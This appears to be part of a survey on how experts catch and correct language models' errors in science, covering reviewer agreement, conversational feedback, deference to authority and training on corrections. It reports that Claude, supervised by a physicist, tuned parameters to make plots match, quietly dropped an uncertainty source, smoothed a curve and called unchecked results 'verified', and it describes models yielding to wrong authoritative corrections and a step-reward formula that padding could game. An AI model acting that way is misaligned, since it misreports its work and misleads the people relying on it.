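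Zhai and colleagues attached two notes to each of their 689 uncertain questions, one on the source of the uncertainty and the other on the expertise needed to resolve it. These notes help whoever takes up the question next, especially since the uncertainty can come from the reviewers as much as from the question. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers could usually decide whether a mathematics answer was right, but they left about two thirds or more of the physics and engineering answers uncertain. Specialists with more time might settle many of these.

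### Measuring agreement between reviewers

An organiser who uses two reviewers will want to know how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead, because reviewers who give the same verdict nearly every time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

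Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 answers. Both call 85 of them right and 5 of them wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each reviewer calling 5 of those wrong. They agree on 90% of the answers. But each reviewer calls 90% of the answers right, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 answers that at least one reviewer calls wrong, they agree on only 5.

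If they had instead agreed that 45 answers were right and 45 were wrong, and disagreed on the other 10, with each calling five of them right, they would again agree on 90%. Chance agreement would now be 50%, and kappa would be 0.80. As models improve, most answers under review will be right, as in the first case, so the raw percentage will become less informative.

Chance agreement is usually lower when there are more categories. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), two of the researchers independently sorted language models' behaviour into eight classes and agreed on 86.3% of cases. Their kappa was 0.806, which implies chance agreement of about 29%. They were applying their own definitions to what a model had done, which is probably easier than deciding whether a scientific claim is true.

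Kappa measures how much reviewers agree, not whether they are right. Two chemists who look up boiling points in the same faulty database will agree perfectly. A low kappa may mean only that the experts use the labels differently, not that they dispute the science.

That seems to have happened when physicists re-examined 250 supposedly wrong answers and found that few were actually wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that two reviewers independently examined 196 of the questions and chose whether the fault lay in the test question or its reference answer, in the grading, or in the model's answer. They agreed on 140, or 71%. In 34 of the 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the test and the other blamed the grading, so both thought the model had made no error. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model had made an error, so they agreed on that point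 in 89% of the 196 cases.

Clearer definitions could have prevented many of the 34 disagreements about the test and the grading. The other 22 disagreements needed someone to re-examine the physics, so an organiser with little expert time should send disagreements of that kind to the third reviewer first.

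## Correcting a model during a conversation

The easiest way to correct a model is to tell it what is wrong and ask it to try again. This can fix the current answer, but it only adds the correction to the model's input for that conversation and doesn't change the model's parameters. Someone who asks the same question in a new conversation will probably get the same wrong answer, unless the developer makes the correction permanent through training.

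### A physicist supervises Claude

In December 2025 Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in quantum field theory. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and a number called the C-parameter describes the spray's shape. The standard methods for predicting how often each value occurs break down at one point, where the distribution has a kink. Claude's task was to fix the prediction there. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) explains that he wanted a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, one he could solve himself and check at every step. He allowed himself only text prompts, which could include calculations by GPT and Gemini but not his own.

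Claude produced a 20-page draft in three days, with plausible equations and plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the real errors. He later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources. Claude left out one source because its effect looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

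The most serious error was in the formula that all the later results depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the problem at first, then took hours to confirm what was wrong. He sent Claude a short message saying "Your collinear sector is wrong", referring to the part that describes particles travelling in nearly the same direction, and told it to derive the missing piece from first principles. That was enough for Claude to correct the formula and recalculate the quantities that depended on it.

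Many smaller errors were also easy to fix once Schwartz identified them. One derivation started from an equation that held only for three particles, and Claude repaired it when Schwartz named the general equation. Claude had also assumed that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in direct proportion to the radiation's energy. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and asked Claude to start over, and Claude found that the relation was quadratic. GPT eventually solved the resulting integral.

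Claude was much less reliable at checking its own work. It reported results as "verified" when it had not checked them. It also tended to stop looking after finding one error, so Schwartz kept asking it to check again until it found no new ones. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he still found a few places where all of them had missed some terms.

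Schwartz spent about 50 to 60 hours over two weeks supervising Claude as it wrote 110 drafts. At the hourly rate of Anthropic's fellowship stipend, those hours would cost roughly $5,000. He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, so the supervision was worthwhile. But it required someone who could have done the calculation himself, and finding the errors was harder than explaining them to the model. This is one expert's account of one project, and nobody knows what share of Claude's errors he caught.

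### Resistance to correct feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use a correction when the person or program giving it has the correct answer. A solver model had up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, it received feedback and tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

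The researchers compared three kinds of feedback. The simplest was only a notice that the answer was wrong. In the second, the solver saw the correct answer, and a worked solution if there was one, and wrote an analysis of its own mistake. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the analysis from the same material. Software hid the final answer if the feedback revealed it.

Better explanations helped a great deal. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations and about 47% when told only that it was wrong. On GPQA's science questions, it reached 96.5% with the explanations and about 86% without them.

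Even so, the solvers did worse than they could have if they had used all the sound feedback. The best ones finished 15–25% below that level on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 still made at the end, and attributed all of those on AIME and at least 86% of those on GPQA to the solver failing to use clear and correct feedback. Two people who classified a sample of the errors agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

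On some multiple-choice questions, the models kept returning to one or two options after being told these were wrong. With four options, a model that crossed off each rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Yet when the researchers asked the models whether they understood the feedback, they answered "yes" more than 95% of the time. A reviewer therefore can't treat a model's "You're right" as a sign that its next answer will be better.

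The effect of feedback also varied with the model's confidence. *Feedback Friction* sampled each answer 50 times to measure how much it varied. When nearly all the samples agreed, feedback produced almost no improvement, whereas in the most varied groups it fixed 40–80% of the initial errors. The paper's first version had ruled out overconfidence as an explanation, but the final abstract states that high-confidence predictions resist correction. Because the samples were taken after the model had seen the feedback, they show how settled the answer was by then, not before the correction. Still, the result suggests that self-consistent errors, already the hardest kind to detect, may also be the hardest to correct in conversation.

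These models are well over a year old. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the newest ones, but related tests from 2026 suggest the problem persists in a different form. In February, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reported that GPT-5 used a teacher's feedback better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, though both left many questions unsolved after several rounds.

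*Seq@K* (October 2026) examined how models revise computer programs. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. But models that changed their programs sometimes changed the wrong part, or fixed the reported error and broke something that had worked. An expert who checks only whether the model fixed the reported error would miss any new errors.

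The quality of the feedback can matter as much as whether the model uses it. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a hard set of mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 82.8% when it received only a reliable verdict on whether each attempt was right, but 74.5% when it received explanations from GPT-5 mini, a weaker model that often could not solve the problems itself.

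### Editing the answer instead of commenting on it

When an expert comments on an answer, the wrong version stays in the conversation and the model reads it again before replying, which can make the model more likely to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models issued commands to software tools, and some of the commands failed. Once a failed command and its error message were in the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same command again in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command's presence in the text, whatever the error message contained.

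Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, propose that the expert correct the error directly in the model's response. If a solution contains the line "5 × 16 = 96", the expert changes 96 to 80 and deletes everything after it that depends on the wrong value. The model then continues from the corrected line as if it had written that line itself.

On several sets of questions, the researchers compared this with ordinary comments, using GPT-5-mini in place of the experts. As a compromise, they also tried giving the model the edited solution as a new message while keeping the old conversation in its context. The table shows the share of questions that two small models had answered correctly by the last round.

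| Questions and model | First attempt | Comments | Edited text sent as a message | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 46% | 61% | 69% |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 6% | 27% | 52% | 53% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 86% | 86% | 93% |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 83% | 85% | 88% |

Most commercial services do not let users edit a model's reply and have it continue from there, but users can send the corrected text as a message instead. On the science questions, this brought most of the benefit of editing the reply directly. It made little difference on the mathematics questions.

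Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to test how conversation history affects later answers. When models could see the full history, they were better at keeping the parts they had already got right, but two of the three models became worse at fixing errors that the feedback had not mentioned. Starting a new conversation with only the latest answer may therefore help when one mistake has affected much of a solution, although the expert then needs to check that the model has kept the correct parts.

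Fifteen researchers also tried editing, commenting, and a mixture of the two to correct a model's summaries of scientific papers they knew well. They rated editing above commenting on every measure, with the largest difference in how tired they felt. After a comment, the model rewrote the whole summary, so they had to read all of it again. They rated the mixture highest, using comments to reorganise a summary and edits to fix details. The ratings don't measure how many errors remained.

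The experiments used only open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the newest models would gain. Editing also requires the expert to know what the correct text should be. Schwartz's short comment had Claude derive the replacement for the faulty formula, which he would have had to do himself before he could edit it.

### Presenting the claim as someone else's

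An expert can also copy a suspect claim out of the model's reasoning and present it as coming from another source. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a model more likely to say the claim is wrong.

The researchers inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning on a mathematics or logic problem and kept only the cases where the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its work. In one condition, the false statement appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the others, an exact copy also appeared as a user message, a tool output, or an entry in the system's memory. Everything else, including the instruction to audit, was the same.

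Repeating the error in a user message significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the error in 53% of problems when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 93% when the user also sent it as a message. In the two combinations without a significant increase, the models already caught at least two thirds of the errors without the user's message. Each figure comes from about 30 problems, so the exact sizes of the increases are uncertain.

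Repeating the claim within one Qwen model's reasoning raised its correction rate by only 7 points, too little to rule out chance. This suggests that the copy did not work simply by drawing attention to the claim. General warnings did not help much either, and telling the same model that its previous thoughts might contain errors reduced its correction rate from 17% to 3%.

This method makes models better at naming an error, but it barely changes their final answers. The models had often already reached the right answer without mentioning that an earlier step was wrong. An explicit correction still helps a reviewer see which step the model has rejected, but the reviewer must already know which claim to copy. In Schwartz's project, finding that claim took hours, although one message was then enough to fix it.

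The wording around the copied claim also affects whether a model adopts it. By default, models that had solved a problem correctly adopted a false claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. When the researchers told one model to treat the memory entry as true and not verify it, its rate rose to 70%.

### Accepting a wrong correction

Models can also give in to a wrong correction. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added one line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, saying that someone thought a particular answer was right. They varied the person's rank and gave no reasons for the answer. On medical questions, the person could be a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician.

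The 11 models were generally more likely to follow people of higher rank, whether those people were right or wrong. The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54% of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, but by 36 points, to 19%, when a physician did. The model also became more confident as it became less accurate, with its probabilities more concentrated on a single option.

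Following an expert can also help a model. The same model's accuracy rose to 92% when the physician endorsed the right answer. If a physician were right on 90% of questions, with errors spread evenly, the model would score about 85% (0.9 × 92% when the physician is right, plus 0.1 × 19% when the physician is wrong). The model would break even with a physician who was right slightly less than half the time, and gain with a more accurate one. But a frontier model has far less to gain, because it already answers most such questions correctly.

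The experiment probably exaggerates how easily a model would give in during a normal conversation. Mammen and colleagues measured the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so even the reasoning models could not work through the question. Many of the models were close to guessing on the mathematics questions. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters.

Larger models can also yield to wrong suggestions, though. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) gave models wrong suggestions on medical questions and scored how much they yielded. When the suggestion came from an expert, the score was nearly seven times as high for DeepSeek-V3.1 and five times as high for Kimi K2, but results for other models varied widely. In October 2026, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reported that models challenged false statements less often when users attributed them to a textbook than to a friend.

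Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that models almost never adopt a false claim from outside. The difference probably depends on whether the model can check the claim. Chen's models had room to reason about short problems they had already solved, while Mammen's had to choose an answer at once, often to a question they didn't know how to answer, which left rank as the main evidence available.

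Schwartz noticed a similar weakness in Claude, a strong model. When he pressed it to think hard about something, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want, even if that answer was not justified. A reviewer who insists on a wrong correction may therefore mistake the model's agreement for independent confirmation.

### How to word a correction

A correction should give the model something it can check instead of a reason to defer. "I am a professor of fluid dynamics, and this is wrong" offers only the expert's authority. For GPT-4o's error in the wind-tunnel problem, a better message would be: "You applied upwinding to the velocity potential. Apply it to the density, run both versions, and compare the results near the shock." If the expert is right, the comparison should show why, and if not, it could reveal the expert's mistake.

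These experiments suggest four habits for reviewers:

1. Quote the first step that fails, in a new message, and ask whether it is correct. A general request to look for mistakes may miss it.
2. Give a calculation, a limiting case with a known answer, or a passage from a source that the model can open. Leave out titles and years of experience.
3. Invite the model to disagree and explain why, and do not repeat the objection more forcefully if it does.
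4. Ask the model to redo everything that depends on the faulty step, then compare the new answer with the old one to make sure the correct parts are still there.

No experiment here tested these habits together on scientists' corrections. The reasons given for a correction can also mislead a model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong answers to problems, along with justifications that another model had produced when it made the same mistake. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best at solving the problems unaided, but they became highly vulnerable to these suggestions. It is therefore safer to support a correction with a calculation that the model can run than with a persuasive paragraph.

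If a correction matters, the reviewer can also ask the original question again in a new conversation, including the new evidence but not the proposed answer. If the model then reaches the expert's answer, its agreement means more than agreement after a long argument. If it gives its old answer again, someone needs to recheck the evidence, because either the expert or the model could be wrong.

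## Training on corrected answers, and which errors that fixes

To make a correction last beyond one conversation, developers have to turn the reviewer's comment into training examples. The format of these examples affects how much work the expert does and what the model learns.

### One correction, four kinds of training example

Suppose a reviewer asks a model about helium in an insulated cylinder. The gas starts at 300 K, and a piston slowly compresses it to half its volume. The model has to find the final temperature, and it answers in four steps:

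1. Helium behaves as an ideal gas, and its volume halves.
2. Pressure times volume stays constant, so the pressure doubles.
3. Temperature is proportional to pressure times volume, so it does not change.
4. The final temperature is 300 K.

The rule in step 2 holds only at constant temperature. Here the piston does work on the gas and no heat can escape, so the gas warms. For helium, pressure × volume^(5/3) stays constant, which gives a final temperature of about 476 K.

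The reviewer could write out a corrected solution, and developers could fine-tune the model to reproduce it. They adjust the model's parameters to reduce this quantity:

fine-tuning loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(token t | question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the corrected solution. A token adds 2.3 to the sum if the model gives it a 10% chance, but only 0.1 if the model gives it a 90% chance. The loss is therefore lowest when the model would write the expert's text word for word. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that minimizing this loss does not directly train the model to solve the problem. The exponent 5/3 takes up a few of perhaps 200 tokens, and the loss weights every token equally. A full solution also takes the expert longer to write than the other kinds of example. If the expert skips a step that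 seems obvious, the model may learn to state the result without deriving it.

Developers can also pair the corrected solution with the wrong one and train the model to prefer the first. A common method, direct preference optimization, uses this loss:

preference loss = −log σ(β · [g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

Here g is the log-probability the model now gives a solution, minus the log-probability it gave the same solution before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the preferred solution's g and the rejected solution's g. At the start both values of g are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely.

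If the model wrote both solutions, the expert only has to choose between them. But the model can reduce its loss by learning any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected solutions. If the preferred solutions are usually longer, it may learn to write longer solutions. Changing as little of the wrong answer as possible is safer, as *RESCUE* (2026) does when it builds sets of questions, wrong responses and corrected responses.

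The rejected solutions also need to contain the kind of error that developers want to remove. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) made rejected physics solutions by inserting errors into how a solution was carried out. They trained four small models on pairs of preferred and rejected solutions, using a variant of the preference loss. Afterwards, conceptual errors appeared in a larger share of every model's wrong answers, rising from 39% to 84% for one model.

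A step label takes the reviewer less time. In the helium example, the reviewer marks step 2 as the first wrong step and stops reading. Jaiswal and colleagues turn such a mark into a score for reinforcement learning:

reward = number of the first wrong step / (number of steps + 1)

The helium solution would score 2/5, or 0.4. A mistake in step 4 would score 0.8, and a solution without mistakes scores 1. One weakness of this formula is that the model could raise the helium solution's score to 5/8, or about 0.63, by adding three harmless steps before the mistake. If reviewers mark a valid but unfamiliar step as wrong, training would also steer the model away from a good method.

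Developers can't safely rely on the model they are training to label steps. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models partial solutions to mathematics problems and the full worked solution to each problem. The models recognised only 13% to 26% of the partial solutions that contained an error.

Finally, the reviewer can write a critique: "Step 2 uses the rule for constant temperature, but the cylinder is insulated." Developers can train the model to write such critiques itself, or to revise its solution after reading one. A critique takes a few sentences and gives a reason that applies to other problems. But a careless critique can spread a new error. If the reviewer writes that the exponent for an insulated gas is always 5/3, the model will get problems about air wrong, because the exponent for air is about 7/5.

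### Expert notes on a model's reasoning

Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of critiques and corrected decisions in *CARF*. They were preparing a systematic review, which gathers all the research on a question, of ways to determine causes of death. Experts had to decide from titles and abstracts which articles to read in full. An article qualified only if it dealt with what people had died of. Many articles mention death but don't deal with its causes. Some, for example, only predict which patients will die.

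An open model with 32 billion parameters judged 3,833 articles without seeing the experts' screening decisions, and disagreed with them on 1,346. An expert then read the model's reasoning in each case and wrote a note on what was wrong with it. For 114 articles, this review also changed the original decision.

The researchers used the results to fine-tune a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model. Where the larger model had disagreed with the experts, the training text included its mistaken reasoning, the expert's note and the verified decision. For the other articles, it included only the reasoning and the decision. The table shows how this model and several alternatives did on 1,000 new articles, of which 166 were eligible. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number.

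| What the model learned from | Eligible articles missed | Ineligible articles accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, expert notes and verified decisions (CARF) | 6 | 119 | 0.719 |
| Verified decisions only | 15 | 106 | 0.714 |
| The larger model's reasoning and decisions, with no expert input | 6 | 325 | 0.492 |
| Reasoning that the larger model wrote to fit the verified decisions | 7 | 178 | 0.632 |
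| Instructions only, without training (Claude Sonnet-5) | 13 | 117 | 0.702 |

CARF missed nine fewer eligible articles than the version trained on decisions alone, but accepted 13 more ineligible ones. That is a good trade for a systematic review, because someone will reject the ineligible articles after reading them in full, whereas a missed article is usually lost. But the F1 scores are almost the same, and the researchers trained each version only once.

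The drop from 325 wrongly accepted articles to 119 doesn't isolate the effect of the notes, because the model without expert input also learned from the larger model's decisions, about a third of which disagreed with the experts'. A better test kept all the verified decisions and varied only the number of notes. The model missed 13 eligible articles with 100 notes, 6 with 500, and 6 with all 1,346. If a note takes five minutes, the first 500 would take 42 hours of expert time and the other 846 about 70 more, with no gain in recall.

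As a shortcut, a developer who has only the expert's answers can ask a model to write reasoning that leads to each one. The version that did this, in the fourth row of the table, accepted about 50% more ineligible articles than CARF did. It also had notes on only 66 articles, so working backward from the answers may not explain the whole difference.

Training on mistakes followed by objections seems to have taught the model to reconsider. It reversed its reasoning on 271 of the 834 ineligible articles and wrongly accepted only 3 of them. It wrongly accepted 116 of the other 563. But it also missed six eligible articles, four of them because it reversed reasoning that had been right.

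### Learning a correction without using it

Qiu and Agarwal got a less encouraging result from a small pilot in mathematics. They used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and chose problems that each model solved only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a human expert, located an error in each wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. A copy of the small model, given the instruction and a worked solution, then continued from the error. The researchers kept the continuations that reached the right answer.

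In the researchers' standard training method, a model learns to match the predictions of a copy that can see the worked solution. The researchers replaced 25%, 50% or all of this training with fine-tuning on the verified corrections. The more corrections a model trained on, the better it predicted the wording of new ones. But every version of the training that used corrections did worse than the standard method when the model had to continue from an error without help. When the model started from the original question, a few versions did slightly better than the standard method, but none did so for both models. When corrections replaced all the standard training, accuracy on a broader set of competition problems fell 7.3 points below its starting level for the smaller model and 2.4 points below for the larger.

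The pilot had only 125 questions for one model and 102 for the other, and the researchers kept 25 and 20 for testing. The untrained models already got 86% to 92% of the test questions right, which left little room for improvement, and a single question was worth 4 or 5 percentage points. Before training, the models could also solve every question some of the time, so their mistakes were occasional slips. We can therefore learn little from the result about errors that a model repeats every time, or about corrections written by experts. It does show that a falling training loss is poor evidence that a model will use what it has learned.

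Woodward and colleagues' larger experiment in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics, supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions from a stronger model, and separately trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On new problems like those in training, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points with fine-tuning and 15 with reinforcement learning. On problems adapted from research papers, it rose by 0.4 points with fine-tuning and 5.9 with reinforcement learning.

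Fine-tuning also reduced how often the model went back to correct itself, from about 24 times per solution to 14. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) similarly warns that fine-tuning can produce "reasoning mimicry", text with the right form but shallow reasoning that fails on new cases. But fine-tuning took only 5 GPU-hours, plus 144 to generate all the solutions, compared with 640 for reinforcement learning.

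### Matching the remedy to the error

These results suggest that developers should identify the kind of error before choosing a training method. The following classification is a rule of thumb.

| Error | Example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The model expands (2x − 1)² as x² − 2x + 1 | Let it run the calculation as code, or train it with step labels |
| Missing or outdated fact | It gives an old boiling point that a better measurement has replaced | Let it look the value up |
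| Wrong method | It applies upwinding to the wrong quantity in a wind-tunnel problem | Train it on worked solutions and step labels for varied problems |
| Wrong concept | It uses the constant-temperature rule for an insulated gas | Train it on critiques and on contrasting cases where the rule does and does not apply |
| Unsettled science | It gives one answer to a question that specialists dispute | Train it to describe the disagreement and lower its confidence |

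Repeated sampling helps distinguish slips from false facts and misunderstood concepts. If a model gets the same question right in seven of ten attempts, it probably made a slip, and writing a long explanation of the theory would waste the expert's time. If it gives the same wrong answer ten times, a reviewer should look for a false fact or a misunderstood concept.

Jaiswal and colleagues measured how step-by-step correction affected three kinds of error. They trained models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2,494 physics problems. An automatic checker, GPT-4o, compared each solution with the reference solution and identified the first wrong step. It then told a model that had misread the problem to read it again, gave relevant formulas to one that had used the wrong principle, and gave the output of a working program to one that had miscalculated. The model then revised its solution and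 received the step-based reward for the new version.

The step-based method raised average accuracy for all four models, in one case from 45% to 64%. Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training on the same problems left that model at 44%. But the step-based method made 60 passes through the problems, compared with three for fine-tuning and one for preference training, so some of the gain may come from the extra passes rather than the feedback.

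Human evaluators then classified the errors in the wrong answers to one of the tests. At best, the share of these answers with a calculation error fell from 56.9% to 23.5% in one model, and the share with a conceptual error fell from 89.7% to 68.7% in another. The share with a conceptual error rose in two of the four models.

An error type can make up a larger share of wrong answers even as its number falls, because the models also gave fewer wrong answers. If the shares applied to all the wrong answers, calculation errors in the first model would have fallen from 38 to 11 per 100 questions, and its conceptual errors from 34 to 27. In another model, Qwen 2.5, conceptual errors would have risen from 27 to 33. These are rough estimates, since the evaluators classified only solutions in the required format. They still suggest that supplying the right arithmetic reduces calculation errors much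 more than supplying the right formula reduces conceptual errors.

Woodward and colleagues found a different pattern. On the 10 problems that improved most under both of their training methods, major factual errors, such as a wrong property of a standard matrix, fell from 0.55 per wrong solution before training to 0.28 after reinforcement learning and 0.32 after fine-tuning. Mathematical errors per wrong solution rose from 0.50 to 0.64 and 0.60, respectively, although their total number fell because the model produced far fewer wrong solutions. Unlike the models in the other study, this one received no worked calculations as feedback, which may explain why its algebra improved less. The two groups also defined their error categories differently. In both studies, a language model supplied the feedback or classified the errors, and the models tested were far smaller than frontier models.

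When the science is unsettled, there is no correct answer to train on, but the form of the training answer still matters. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Kang and colleagues that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it learned to give to such questions in training. Questions that reviewers have labelled "disputed" or "cannot be answered", paired with answers that explain the problem, could therefore make useful training examples. Developers can also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, to reward such answers.

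### Why a corrected fact may not spread

Suppose reviewers correct a solvent's boiling point from 80 °C to 110 °C. The model should now also say that water boils before the solvent, and it may need to change its advice on separating the two by distillation. But the training example contains only the boiling point, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model gets these consequences right.

When one fact in a model changes, other facts that depend on it should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They studied knowledge editing, which changes a single fact in a model, often by altering selected parameters. Their test contains 5,000 edits and checks both what should change and what should stay the same. For example, after adding a sibling for the musician Prince, they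 asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. The editing methods usually changed the fact itself but often failed on its consequences. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

Newer methods still have this problem. In *SUIT* (2025), two of them passed every test that used another name for the same subject, but they scored only 21% and 26% on logical consequences and zero on questions like the one about Paisley Park Records. Even these scores may overstate what the methods can do, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the questions about consequences appear word for word in the edited fact, so a model can get them right by copying.

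One remedy is to correct the related facts at the same time. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) did this for chains of two to four linked facts and scored 9.4% higher than the best earlier method, with the largest advantage on the longest chains. The test covered only 200 cases on one 8-billion-parameter model, but it suggests a simple addition to a reviewer's form, a list of what else must change if the correction is right.

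### Why new facts can disturb old ones

Teaching a model new facts can also make it worse at recalling facts it already knew. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues found that a model hallucinated more as the proportion of new facts in its fine-tuning data increased. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not, then tested the models on other facts they had known before fine-tuning.

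Accuracy on those other facts first reached 93%, as the models got used to the question format, and then fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers left out the new facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

Training a model on unfamiliar facts may cause errors by teaching it to answer even when it lacks the information, or by using up its capacity to store facts. Researchers tested both explanations by teaching models invented facts about places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the models began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The main cause therefore seems to be interference between similar names. This could be a particular problem in chemistry, where many compounds have similar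 names, but the experiment did not test that.

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ · (difference from the earlier model's predictions)

The earlier model is a copy saved before training on the new facts, and λ sets how strongly training keeps the new model's predictions close to the old one's. With this term, the models learned almost as many new facts as without it and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. The largest model in the experiment had 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models. For a value that changes often, letting the model look it up is still simpler because it avoids retraining.

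### Learning which reviewers to trust

All these methods treat the reviewer's correction as right. If several reviewers contribute labels and some are less reliable than others, developers can instead estimate how far to trust each one. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for questions with a fixed set of K possible answers. They assume that a reviewer's label appears with this probability:

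p(label) = β · p_model(label) + (1 − β)/K

Here p_model is the model's own probability for the label, and β is the reviewer's reliability, from 0 (guessing at random) to 1. The method learns β for each reviewer while it trains the model. This requires a record of who supplied each label, but not the true answers.

Suppose a question has four options, and a reviewer picks one to which the model gives a 1% chance. In ordinary fine-tuning, raising that chance to 99% would cut the loss from 4.6 to 0.01, so the label would strongly affect the model. The loss would fall from 3.4 to 0.1 with β = 0.9, but only from 1.5 to 1.1 with β = 0.1, where the label would have little effect.

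Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on labels that crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, gave to online comments and film reviews. They deliberately combined some of the most and least accurate workers. On the three datasets where the workers' accuracy varied widely, REALM beat the best alternative by 2.9 percentage points on average. On a fourth, labeled by trained raters who were about equally accurate, it made no difference. In simulations, REALM still helped when unreliable reviewers made the same kind of error every time, but usually less than when their errors were random.

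REALM is harder to apply when scientists are reviewing high-confidence errors. Its tests used models with less than a billion parameters and involved no scientific experts. It also gives each reviewer one reliability score for a whole task, although a chemist may be excellent on reaction mechanisms and weak on spectroscopy. The score depends partly on how well the reviewer's labels fit the model's predictions. If one specialist recognises an error that the model and the other reviewers all share, REALM could therefore rate that specialist as unreliable. Developers should settle such disagreements from primary evidence before training, and use learned reliability scores only for routine labels.

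## Rewards built from expert judgement: rubrics and penalties for false confidence

Corrected solutions, critiques and step labels all require an expert to read individual answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, far more than experts could mark. An expert can instead write a rubric of weighted criteria for each question, and a model judge can apply it to every answer. Suppose a rubric takes two hours to write, and the model answers the question 16 times in each of ten passes through the training questions. The judge then scores 160 answers, which would take an expert about 27 hours to mark at ten minutes each.

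Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence honestly. This can lead the model to express doubt about a wrong answer it would otherwise have stated confidently, though it doesn't supply the right one.

### Scoring two answers with a rubric

The question about compressing helium in an insulated cylinder shows how a rubric works. The right answer is about 476 K, and the known confident error is to use the rule for constant temperature and answer 300 K. An expert who has seen that error can write a criterion for it, which is the fourth in this table.

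| Criterion | Weight | Answer A: 300 K | Answer B: 378 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that no heat escapes, so the piston's work warms the gas | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Uses the rule that pressure × volume^(5/3) stays constant, or an equivalent | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Gives a final temperature of about 476 K | 1.0 | No | No |
| Avoids the rule that pressure × volume stays constant | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| States that helium behaves as an ideal gas | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

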